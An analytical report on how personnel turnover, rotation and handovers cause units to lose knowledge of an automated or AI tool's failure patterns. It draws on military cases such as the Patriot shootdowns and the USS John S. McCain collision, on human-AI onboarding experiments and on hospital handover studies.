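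Both studies suggest that a crew loses more when an experienced gunner leaves the job than when the members don't know each other. A planning section may still lose knowledge when it replaces people with others who have used the tool before, because nobody's job title shows who knows about the tool's mistakes. In a tank crew, the jobs are fixed, so a new commander knows without asking who aims the gun. In the radio-building experiment by Liang and colleagues, where members had to work out who knew what, groups that had trained together did better. Eaton and Neff thought that familiarity might matter more in tasks less structured than their gunnery test.

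The gunnery test may also have been too easy in ways that mattered. Kress found no link between a commander's experience and the crew's score, and suspected that the test didn't require some of a commander's most important skills. Nearly all the targets were close enough for the crew to fire without measuring the range, and crews could use the sights and methods they knew best. Such a test can't show whether a crew has lost the ability to handle a rare and difficult target. An exercise that graded the planning section on how quickly it produced summaries would have the same weakness, because the tool makes its error in only 1 summary in 200.

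### Why some studies find no loss

Outside the military, several researchers have also looked for harm from turnover and found none. *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, by López and Suñé, reviews this work, much of it by Linda Argote and colleagues. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. They found forgetting, meaning that older experience counted for less, but the rates at which the yards hired and lost workers did not significantly affect productivity. A later study of 36 pizza stores also failed to link forgetting to turnover.

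One reason may be that a turnover rate counts only how many people leave. David and Brachet describe two identical firms, one of which replaces a highly experienced paramedic and the other a fairly new one. Their turnover rates are the same, but the first firm has lost much more experience. In the Mississippi data, firms' hiring and separation rates had no significant link with ambulance times once the analysis compared each area with itself over time. But a leaver's experience lost 63 percent of its value in a quarter, while a stayer's lost only 23 percent. Turnover rates alone would not have shown this difference. Similarly, if four of the planning section's twelve people leave, its turnover is one-third whether they include all three who know about the locations or none of them.

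Another reason may be that a shipyard keeps much of its knowledge in its equipment, layout and procedures, which stay when a welder leaves. A staff that has just started using a language-model tool has less knowledge stored this way. The tool stays when the captain leaves, but it has no record of the mistakes the captain caught unless somebody made one.

López and Suñé suspected that researchers had also measured productivity too infrequently, since a drop could start and end between observations months apart. So they followed one production line shift by shift, for 225 shifts in 2005 and 2006. Its workers cut salted codfish with a fast mechanical saw. The work took little technical knowledge but a lot of practice, and beginners were slow because they were afraid of the blade. At first about three permanent employees ran the line. When demand rose, the firm increased the number to between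 six and ten, partly with nine temporary workers who came and went. Later the line settled at five or six people, nearly all permanent.

The equipment, layout and supervisors stayed essentially the same, so changes in productivity probably came from changes in the workforce. López and Suñé report that productivity fell even though the line's total output to date, the usual measure of experience, kept growing. They attribute this to *dilution*, in which newcomers lower the group's average experience. If three beginners join three workers who have 100 shifts each, the average drops from 100 to 50, although nobody has left or forgotten anything.

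This was a single line doing manual work, and a planner with a bad summary faces no physical danger, such as a blade, to encourage caution. Dilution could still affect staffs, which often take in extra people before a deployment. If the planning section grows from twelve to eighteen, the three who know about the locations go from a quarter of the section to a sixth. Most turnover figures would not show this because nobody has left.

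How a unit is organized may also affect how much it loses to turnover. *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (Carley, 1992) simulated organizations that faced a series of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to understand completely. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover did less harm to hierarchies, particularly when the problem could not be divided into separate parts. This suggests that a planning section in which everyone pools what they notice may learn the tool's faults soonest and then lose the most in the summer moves. The simulated members learned only from their own experience on the job. Real planners can also read notes their predecessors left, so the simulation may exaggerate the loss.

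### When a departure helps

A unit can gain when someone with a false belief about a tool leaves. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) makes a general argument of this kind with a simulation. The simulated organization has a shared set of beliefs, called its code. Members gradually adopt the code, and the code gradually incorporates the beliefs of members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. If members adopt the code too quickly, they all agree before the organization has learned what the best-informed members knew, and the code stops improving.

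A moderate amount of turnover keeps this from happening. On average, March's newcomers know less than the people they replace, but they are more likely to know something that the code doesn't. Turnover also helps when the world changes, because an organization whose members all agree can't learn from any of them that its beliefs are out of date. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that low turnover helps and that it offsets the harm of members adopting the code too quickly.

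The planning section could easily reach this kind of premature agreement. Suppose the major banned the tool for anything to do with bridges after one bad summary, although it handles bridges well. Nobody will find this out while everyone obeys the ban. A successor who has never heard of it might try the tool on a bridge in the first week and find that it works, but only if the ban ends when the major leaves. If the ban is in the section's written instructions, the successor will probably follow it, and nobody will be left who can explain the reason for it.

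An update to the tool can also make old knowledge worthless. David and Brachet point out that turnover harms a firm less when new technology has already made its workers' experience obsolete. If the developer replaces the model in June and the captain leaves in July, some of what the captain knew is already out of date, so the section loses less than if the captain had left in May. But the section doesn't know which rules still hold. The captain, who knows what the old errors looked like, would have been one of the best people to notice that they had stopped or new ones had begun.

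When people leave, a unit loses both true and false beliefs about the tool, but it is more likely to relearn the true ones. The tool will keep misplacing units when reports conflict, so the section can rediscover that rule. The ban on bridges came from a coincidence that may never recur. Over several rotations, a unit that keeps learning should end up with fewer false rules, but it will miss errors while it relearns the true ones.

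How much the section loses while relearning the rule depends mostly on whether its members share the errors they notice. To be 95 percent sure of catching the three errors that suggest a pattern, the section needs 35 working days if members share and 420 if they don't. It receives three bad summaries every five working days and misses about 70 percent of them, so while relearning the rule it would miss about 15 if members share and about 175 if they don't. A unit whose members don't share probably loses far more when the captain's rule disappears than it gains from the end of the ban on bridges.

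## Patriot missile crews and the USS John S. McCain

Ambulance and tank crews do the work themselves, so turnover mostly reduces their skill. Crews who supervise automation also need to know when the machine is wrong, and two American cases show what can happen when they don't. In 2003, crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2017, sailors on the destroyer USS John S. McCain misunderstood their steering console and turned the ship into the path of a tanker. Both cases had several causes, and neither system used a language model, but investigators asked what the crews had known about their equipment.

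### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or another kind of threat. An operator must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that leaving the battle to a computer made sense for Safeguard because commanders in a nuclear war would accept almost any risk of a mistaken shot. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where its software is more likely to misclassify something. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances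 to step in.

Ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to manage each step, so the Army had good reason to want automation. To know when to rely on it, crews had to know which of the system's classifications to doubt.

### Warnings before 2003

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that errors in classifying or identifying tracks nearly led to friendly fire in that war. No crew hit a friendly aircraft, and the Army left the war confident in automatic mode, although outside scientists disputed how well Patriot had worked against the Scuds.

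In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on how people supervise automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He warned the people who developed the system and its training, and wrote a paper about it, but they didn't change their plans. After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist from the investigating team then told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

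Hawley is describing his own foresight here, but his warning wasn't the only one. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an official Army report, says a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and word of it did not reach operator training, tactics or the units' standing procedures. The report does not make clear whether anyone told the users. If someone did, the users took little effective action, as often happens with written warnings.

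Meanwhile, the Army reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley gives no figures for either reduction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

Testers and at least one psychologist knew of a failure pattern more than a decade before the shootdowns, so the Army had evidence of it. If nobody passed this knowledge on to the crews of 2003, they could not have lost it through rotation. Rotation could still have mattered by removing the people who had seen the close calls. Twelve years is long enough for four consecutive 36-month tours, so few of the operators at the consoles in 1991 can still have been there in 2003. Some may have become sergeants or warrant officers who trained the next crews. Hawley does not trace what happened to them or whether they told their successors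 about the close calls.

### The Tornado and the F-18

In the first shootdown, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defense, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before any shot. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. Later, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead. Three aircrew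 died in the two shootdowns.

According to Hawley, the director either did not know that readying the launchers would fire them or forgot it under pressure. This fact can be stated in one sentence, like the hypothetical captain's rule about conflicting reports. A long-serving director would not necessarily have known it, because units had adopted the standby practice only after the Tornado was shot down. A director who understood the automatic mode well could have worked it out, but one who had only practiced set procedures might not have.

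Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents, while Kahn and colleagues count three because they include a case in which someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The battery was the target in that case, so the incident provides no evidence about what Patriot crews knew of their own system.

Hawley's 2007 report counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the campaign, nine of them successful shots at ballistic missiles and two at friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18 percent of engagements, but in such a small sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 52 percent. With so few engagements, most crews must have had little or no experience of firing in combat, so they depended on tests, simulators and other units to learn when to rely on the system. A planner who reads ten summaries a day gets regular chances to catch a tool's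 mistakes, so a planning section can learn more from its own work and has more knowledge to lose when people leave.

### Experience as one cause among several

In his 2007 report, Hawley partly blames personnel practices. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, both in the battery's engagement control station and at the battalion center above it. He also blames the unfixed classification errors, a culture of trusting the system without question, and designers who automated functions without working out what would be left for people to do. Training relied on what the Army's board of inquiry called rote drills. Hawley concludes that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

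More experienced crews might therefore have made the same mistakes. The report cites earlier research on crews that believe they are ready for combat because they are good at routines, even though those routines constrain them in a real fight. Another three years of the same drills could have made the crews faster and more confident without teaching them when to doubt a classification.

The best measurements of experience among Patriot operators predate the shootdowns. In a RAND study, *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) examined operators' results on written tests and in simulated air battles. Soldiers with higher scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the military's entrance exam, protected their sites better, destroyed more hostile aircraft and used fewer missiles. A one-category difference on that test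 mattered at least as much as a year of operator experience or frequent training. After aptitude, operator and unit experience affected performance most consistently.

According to these results, a unit loses something when a practiced operator leaves, but a replacement from the next aptitude category up could make up for about a year of lost experience. Aptitude is probably a poorer substitute for knowledge of the software's errors than for general experience. A bright newcomer may quickly learn to fight an air battle but has no way to know about a classification fault that the training leaves out.

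### What the Army changed

After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. Hawley thinks the most important change in the Army was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army added checks on the decision to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system about a classification.

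The Army also changed the equipment. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe, which prevents a launch until an operator explicitly consents. It has the same effect as leaving launchers on standby but avoids the problem the tactical director ran into. Turnover cannot undo a change like this because it does not depend on anyone's memory.

However, consent helps only if the operator knows when to refuse. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. They presumably mean the Tornado incident, since Hawley reports that the batteries in the F-18 incident were in automatic mode.

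The new measures did not quickly solve the problem. From late 2005 to mid-2006, Hawley's team watched a Patriot unit prepare for a test of new software written partly in response to the shootdowns. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives. Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still too frequent during the test. This was only three years after the shootdowns, and the Army had already investigated them and the test's organizers knew what to look for.

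Hawley's team and the air defense school then tried a different kind of training, in which military experts coached crews through deliberate practice. The trial went well. The Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but mostly did not adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

### How long crews stay

In the same Armed Forces Journal article, Hawley says his team found Patriot units to be "very turbulent places personnelwise." Some soldiers were needed for two wars and others left in routine transitions, but much of the turbulence came from the normal workings of the Army's personnel system. Hawley writes that research suggests an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent. On a tour of two to three years, many would leave around the time they reached that level, or before.

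In 2017 he wrote that crews still did not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become proficient, and that routine personnel practices interfered with building expertise. Training had not become substantially longer. In tests of software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, especially when events departed from the script.

Other sources support part of Hawley's account. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for more human control and for training on confusing scenarios. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. But the claim that turnover kept crews from developing expertise rests mainly on Hawley's observations. He gives no figures for how long operators stayed and doesn't compare stable crews with unstable ones, so it is impossible to tell how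 much it would have helped to keep operators in place longer.

The Army's recent reorganization of air defense jobs doesn't show whether crews now stay longer. The Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026) created a specialty for soldiers who troubleshoot and repair Patriot and other air defense systems. Army Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) reported that the Army would form it by merging 14E, whose soldiers operate and fire the systems, with 14T, whose soldiers look after the launchers. About 300 soldiers were to start by October 1.

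Task & Purpose's *New Army air defense repairer job* contradicts the report of a full merger. It quotes Colonel Angela Chipman of the Army's personnel staff, who said that both old specialties would stay for the foreseeable future but shrink slightly. Her account fits the Army's message, which describes a repairer, better than the merger report does. Most of the people who run the air battle will therefore probably still be 14E specialists for now.

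The new job could raise or lower expertise. A soldier who repairs the equipment may understand its faults better than one who only operates it. But Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026), which assumes a full merger, warns that soldiers would have to stay proficient in two complex jobs and that burnout is already a serious concern. None of these announcements and reports gives the average time operators spend at a Patriot console.

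The growth of the Patriot force may matter more than the new specialty. MilitarySpot's *Army Adds More Patriot Battalions* (2025) reports plans for up to four additional battalions in what it calls the Army's most stressed element. New battalions need experienced operators, and the Army can get them quickly only from existing battalions. Moving them would dilute experience, as adding new workers did on the codfish line, even if nobody left the Army.

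### The Navy's Aegis system

The Navy's ship-based Aegis system, like Patriot, can track, identify and fire at targets without human input. Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to show how organizations shape people's trust in automation. In their account, the Army favored the machine's decisions, while the Navy favored people's. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning.

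It would be easy to credit the Navy's caution to more experienced crews, but the study gives no figures for tenure in either service, and sailors rotate too. Other differences could explain the contrast:

- **Staffing.** In a Patriot battery, two people in a van ran the engagement, so fewer colleagues could catch a mistake.
- **Design.** Aegis crews can switch on automatic functions one at a time, such as identifying tracks within a chosen area. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.
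- **Mission.** After 1991 the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for people to decide.
- **Doctrine and training.** The Army's default was automatic engagement, and its drills rewarded speed.

The Navy's approach has not prevented disasters either. Extreme stress can lead even trained people to disregard a correct output. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first Aegis ships, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian vessels, reported a descending military aircraft.

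A month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the team in the ship's combat information center mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and that the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, so this was not purely a human error.

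According to the U.S. Navy's summary of the investigation, the causes were too little training between the cruiser and the rest of its carrier group, poor cohesion across the group, and sailors who did not speak up forcefully enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. These findings suggest that experienced people can still make mistakes if they have not worked with the units around them, but neither source identifies turnover as a cause. The few known disasters also don't show which service has the safer approach, since Kahn and colleagues don't compare how often the two systems faced similar decisions.

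### The John S. McCain

Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the McCain entered the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says that at 5:19 a.m. the commanding officer noticed the helmsman struggling to do both. The officer ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles while the helmsman kept the steering.

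While trying to transfer the throttles, the watch accidentally sent steering control to the lee helmsman's console. They also unlinked the two throttles, which had been moving together. The helmsman believed the ship had lost steering, but the crew could have steered it the whole time, according to *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a summary by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. Uneven thrust and a brief rudder order from a backup station helped swing the ship to port, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

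The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) found that three key members of the bridge watch were on temporary assignment from another ship, and that the Navy had qualified them on the McCain without adequate training on the differences between the two ships' equipment. According to a separate investigation report quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, several sailors on watch came from a warship with "significantly different" steering controls, and inadequate training and familiarization may have contributed.

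The permanent crew lacked this knowledge too. The U.S. Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the commanding officer and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure, so the three newcomers could not have learned it from them, even with a careful handover. They could not have relied on the ship's documents either. The NTSB later asked the Navy to write procedures for shifting steering and thrust between stations, to explain in the manuals how to link and unlink the throttles, and to require bridge crews to demonstrate the transfers.

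The crew was running the console in a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering. gCaptain, a maritime news site, quotes the NTSB's finding that the design of the touch-screen controls increased the chance of the errors that led to the collision. It also notes that the system had worked for years without a major incident because sailors found workarounds. Crews probably never wrote down many of these workarounds, and a sailor on loan from another ship would not have known them.

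Fatigue also contributed to the McCain's collision. The *Comprehensive Review* compared the collision with three other Navy accidents in 2017. All four ships had passed their navigation certifications, but their sailors had qualified without becoming proficient. The review mentions watchstanders on loan from another ship only in the McCain's case. Temporary assignment may have made that collision more likely, but the Navy was evidently producing underprepared bridge crews even without it.

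The temporary assignment still shows how a formal qualification can hide a loss of knowledge. The Navy treated the three sailors as qualified, although part of what they knew applied to different controls. Similarly, if a planner moved from a section that uses Gemini to one that uses ChatGPT, the new section could count the planner as an experienced AI user, and both might miss that the failure patterns had changed.

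## Handing over to the next crew

Nobody had properly trained the three sailors on loan to the McCain to use its steering console. Crews usually pass on this kind of knowledge at a handover. No published study appears to have followed knowledge of an AI tool through a military handover, so the evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, audits of the war in Afghanistan, laboratory experiments and hospitals.

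### Two weeks side by side

An officer who is leaving a post prepares a continuity file with the job's procedures, schedules and contacts. The successor arrives before the officer leaves, and first watches the officer do the job, then does it while the officer watches. Soldiers call this a left-seat, right-seat ride, after the driver and passenger of a vehicle. The successor takes full responsibility at an agreed time.

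Whole units follow similar steps. According to Armchair General, in a relief in place one unit replaces another on the same ground, normally on the orders of a commander over both. A formal transfer of authority then makes the incoming unit responsible for the mission. JSOM's *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) tells medics in the Army's Ranger units to pass on everything they have learned, and reminds the incoming unit to confirm what it hears.

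Many handovers fall short of this. *Optimizing Army Leader Changeover* (Rushing, 2025), written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, draws on feedback from 21 soldiers, ranging from sergeants first class to colonels. The standard overlap is two weeks, or 30 days for a new commander, largely because commanders have to account for the unit's property. But moving dates and operations often cut this to days or hours, and sometimes the outgoing leader leaves before the new one arrives. Incoming leaders then use their subordinates as continuity books. In the invented planning section, that would work only if the newcomer happened to ask the captain, the major or the sergeant about the AI tool.

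Even two weeks is a short time to learn about a rare error. Suppose the captain and a successor read ten summaries a day together for ten working days. If the tool misplaces a unit in 1 summary out of 200, there is a 39 percent chance that it will do so at least once in those 100 summaries. In about three handovers out of five, the successor would watch the captain open the original reports around five times and find nothing wrong. Even with the 30 days that a new commander gets, the successor would see no error in about one handover out of three. The captain therefore needs to keep the bad summary about the engineer company, and the original reports, to show the successor.

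Rushing recommends a one-page brief for each post, backed by a shared digital folder. The suggested headings are critical tasks, recurring meetings, digital resources, and ongoing initiatives, issues and challenges. A tool's failure patterns could go under the last heading, but an officer filling in the page during a move might not think of them.

Some commands manage the overlap more closely. The U.S. Army's *Taking the Baton* describes an experiment at the Cyber Center of Excellence in which a general drafts and manages a detailed two-week transition plan for every incoming colonel. The evidence that this works is anecdotal, and a general is unlikely to do the same for a captain in a planning section.

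### A second order of trucks

*Staffing the Mission* (2024), a report by SIGAR, the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction spending, found that tours during the two-decade war in Afghanistan typically lasted less than a year. Between 2003 and 2009, eight Army National Guard units in turn took responsibility for training the Afghan army. Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) reported that thorough handovers between training teams were rare, and that newcomers often knew little about what the Afghans had already learned. Successive teams taught them the same small-arms tactics.

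In 2013, new staff at the command that developed the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million for specialized cargo trucks. They did not know that the White House and the National Security Council had already approved an identical request from their predecessors. They bought the trucks even though the Afghan government did not need them. In 2016, another rotation requested ammunition that the previous one had judged unnecessary.

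One sentence from a predecessor would have prevented either mistake. Knowledge that is easy to pass on can still be lost if predecessor and successor never meet, or if neither realizes it matters. SIGAR found that police advisers often had little or no contact with the people they replaced, and that as late as 2017 the military had no formal system for giving departing personnel time for a handover.

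Some newcomers also ignored what they heard. A defense contractor told SIGAR that many incoming units wanted to do things their own way, and an officer described units making changes before they understood the consequences. A successor who has used a better AI tool elsewhere could easily dismiss the captain's warning in the same way.

SIGAR recommends that departing staff write a detailed exit memo and that their replacements be required to read it. Its findings rest on interviews and individual cases, and it does not compare teams that had good handovers with those that had bad ones. SIGAR also doubts that longer tours alone would have solved the problem, since many officials rarely left their compounds and would have learned little from another year inside.

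### From the captain's rule to the sergeant's suspicion

A file can hold settings, passwords, report formats, contacts and written rules such as the captain's. But a contact entry gives the successor only a name and a phone number, not the other person's trust. According to SIGAR, new advisers in Afghanistan generally needed several months to build that trust before they could be effective.

The sergeant's sense of when a unit has stood still too long is harder to pass on. The sergeant might become suspicious only a few times during the two-week overlap, and the newcomer would see the sergeant open a report but would not know why.

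The sergeant could instead spend an afternoon with the newcomer going through 30 old summaries whose true locations the section now knows. The newcomer would mark the doubtful ones, hear which ones the sergeant would have doubted and why, and then see the answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students acted on an assistant's bad record only when they got quick feedback, which this exercise would provide. It would pass on only part of the sergeant's judgment, but it would show the newcomer far more suspicious cases than two weeks of ordinary work.

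### Telling newcomers what an AI gets wrong

Experiments have tested whether written warnings about an AI's weak spots help people who have not discovered them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's answers. A third group saw the answers plus a warning on the types of item that the AI often got wrong. The warning might be that the model was only 20 percent accurate on that type. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in another.

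On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the warnings scored higher than people working alone. They did not score higher on satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90 percent right. But compared with the AI's answers alone, adding the warnings significantly improved accuracy in only one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. In that group, people who had the AI without warnings had followed it into mistakes that people working alone avoided.

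The reviews show how a warning can fail. Each review was either genuine or fake, so on reviews where the AI was right only 20 percent of the time, doing the opposite would have been right 80 percent of the time. Participants who saw the warning still did not do significantly better on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the participants did not know whether to override the AI. The captain's rule is more useful because it includes a check that can settle whether to do so.

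The warnings did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. Cabrera and colleagues believe that people relied on the AI more for items without a warning. This was sensible in the experiment because the AI was right on 95 percent of those items. A planning section that has tested only one failure pattern cannot be as sure that the rest of its summaries are right.

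These warnings appeared next to the items they concerned, whereas a newcomer after a handover has to remember the rule and recognize when it applies. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested something closer to a handover by giving people a short training session before they started work. Their program compared people's answers with an AI's to find the kinds of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each kind in words, and the session taught people when to use the AI and when to ignore it.

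One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People who used the AI without training were right 77.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than people working alone or the AI alone. With training, they were right 82.6 percent of the time. A simpler session, based on another method of finding weak spots, led to 80.4 percent accuracy, which was not significantly better than no training. Each condition had about 50 people, who judged 20 photographs each.

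The second task used multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Trained participants scored 74.4 percent and untrained ones 75.0, so the training did not raise scores. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people could already tell when to be careful. When a summary leaves out a location without any sign of uncertainty, a newcomer to the planning section may benefit more from having been told about that kind of failure.

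This second task also produced the closest thing to undue distrust in either study. One group had no training but saw, beside each question, a recommendation on whether to use the AI's answer. They accepted the AI's answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people without recommendations, and their accuracy fell by about five points to 69.8 percent. The fall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, people working alone got only 53 percent right and the AI got 73 percent, so ignoring the AI could greatly reduce these participants' accuracy.

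Mozannar and colleagues also mention one of their earlier experiments, in which participants studied examples and described the AI's weak spots themselves. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the people who wrote accurate ones performed significantly better than the rest. A captain who shows a successor the bad summary should therefore also state the rule. Otherwise, the successor might wrongly conclude that the problem is river crossings.

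Evidence from the last two years is thin. In their 2025 work on how a model's errors cluster, Stringham and colleagues also taught people about known weak spots. The teaching helped people predict when the model would fail, but it did not show the same benefit for how accurately the person and the model worked together, so someone can know a failure pattern and still not use it.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 1,074 participants in total. In one of them, 249 people solved logic problems, and some took a tutorial between two rounds. Those who had misjudged their own performance became better at judging it. But on problems where the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed final accuracy by about −1 point (margin −9 to +6). The tutorial taught self-assessment rather than the AI's failure patterns, so the result shows only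 that general caution is a poor substitute for specific warnings.

General caution can also do harm. Liu also reanalyzed an experiment on judging art, in which the 244 participants who did best when the AI misled them tended to do worse when it was right. A captain who simply tells a successor not to trust the tool might prevent a misplaced unit but lose the hours the tool saves.

### Groups that replace one member at a time

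A newcomer also learns from colleagues who stay, and a laboratory experiment has tested what happens to a group's habits as its members are replaced. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published a study of a visual illusion in which a stationary point of light seems to move in a dark room. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, reports that the first groups consisted mostly of stooges who exaggerated the illusion, and that real participants went along with them. Jacobs and Campbell then replaced the stooges with real participants, and later replaced those with others. Reports stayed exaggerated for several replacements after the last stooge had left, but gradually fell to a normal level.

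Karl Weick and David Gilfillan followed this in 1971 with groups that learned a strategy for solving a task. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports that the groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy through many replacements but soon dropped a more complicated one. This suggests that a true rule is more likely to survive rotation if it is easy to follow than if it takes effort, such as opening two original reports and comparing their times.

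False rules can last longer when people can't easily tell what works. Caldwell and Eve had chains of five people build towers out of spaghetti and modeling clay, and paid them more for taller towers. Each person saw photographs of the previous two towers, and the first photographs in a chain showed one of two designs. Half the participants wrongly believed that their tower would be tested for stability before it was measured. In those chains, the third, fourth and fifth builders still copied the original design more often than chance, even though they had never seen the original photographs. In the other chains, the original design no longer had any influence by then.

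People copied the two designs about equally well, although one produced shorter towers. A habit's survival therefore didn't show that it worked. A planning section often learns a unit's true location late or never, so the major's ban on using the tool for bridges could survive several rotations as easily as the captain's useful rule.

Baum and colleagues examined how old members teach new ones. Their groups of four chose between red and blue word puzzles, and every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member. A red puzzle paid each person 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but forced the group to wait. When the wait was three minutes, a group solving about one puzzle a minute earned 10 cents a minute per person from red and about 6 from blue. All six groups in this version strongly preferred red by the time three newcomers had joined. When the wait was one minute, blue paid 12.5 cents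 a minute, but the groups preferred it only weakly and often switched.

The observers sorted what members told each other into accurate explanations, inaccurate explanations (which they called "mythology"), and orders given without a reason. A newcomer to a planning section may hear all three about the section's AI tool.

The groups' weak preference for blue also suggests how the captain's rule might fade, since most checks find nothing wrong. A successor who expects this is less likely to stop checking after five clean checks.

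These groups overlapped, as a section does under staggered replacement. Caldwell and Eve's builders, who saw only photographs, were more like a unit that arrives after its predecessors have left. All of these experiments used simple tasks in which participants had no professional stake, and replacements came minutes rather than months apart.

### What hospitals gained from a format

Hospitals have better evidence on handovers than armies do, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift and researchers can count the errors. I-PASS, a standard format for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action items, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

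Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS and training at nine residency programs in the United States and Canada, and compared error rates before and after. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* reports 24 medical errors and 4 preventable cases of harm per 100 admissions beforehand. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, errors then fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent, which would leave about 18 errors and 3 cases of harm. No comparison group kept its old handovers over the same period, so other improvements could account for part of the fall.

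Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, reviewed 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of the nine elements they tracked had clearly improved, but they found no significant difference in outcomes such as readmission within 30 days. A planning section with complete and tidy handover files might likewise miss as many bad summaries as before.

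People also have to keep using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes getting them to do so as the program's most evident weakness, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent.

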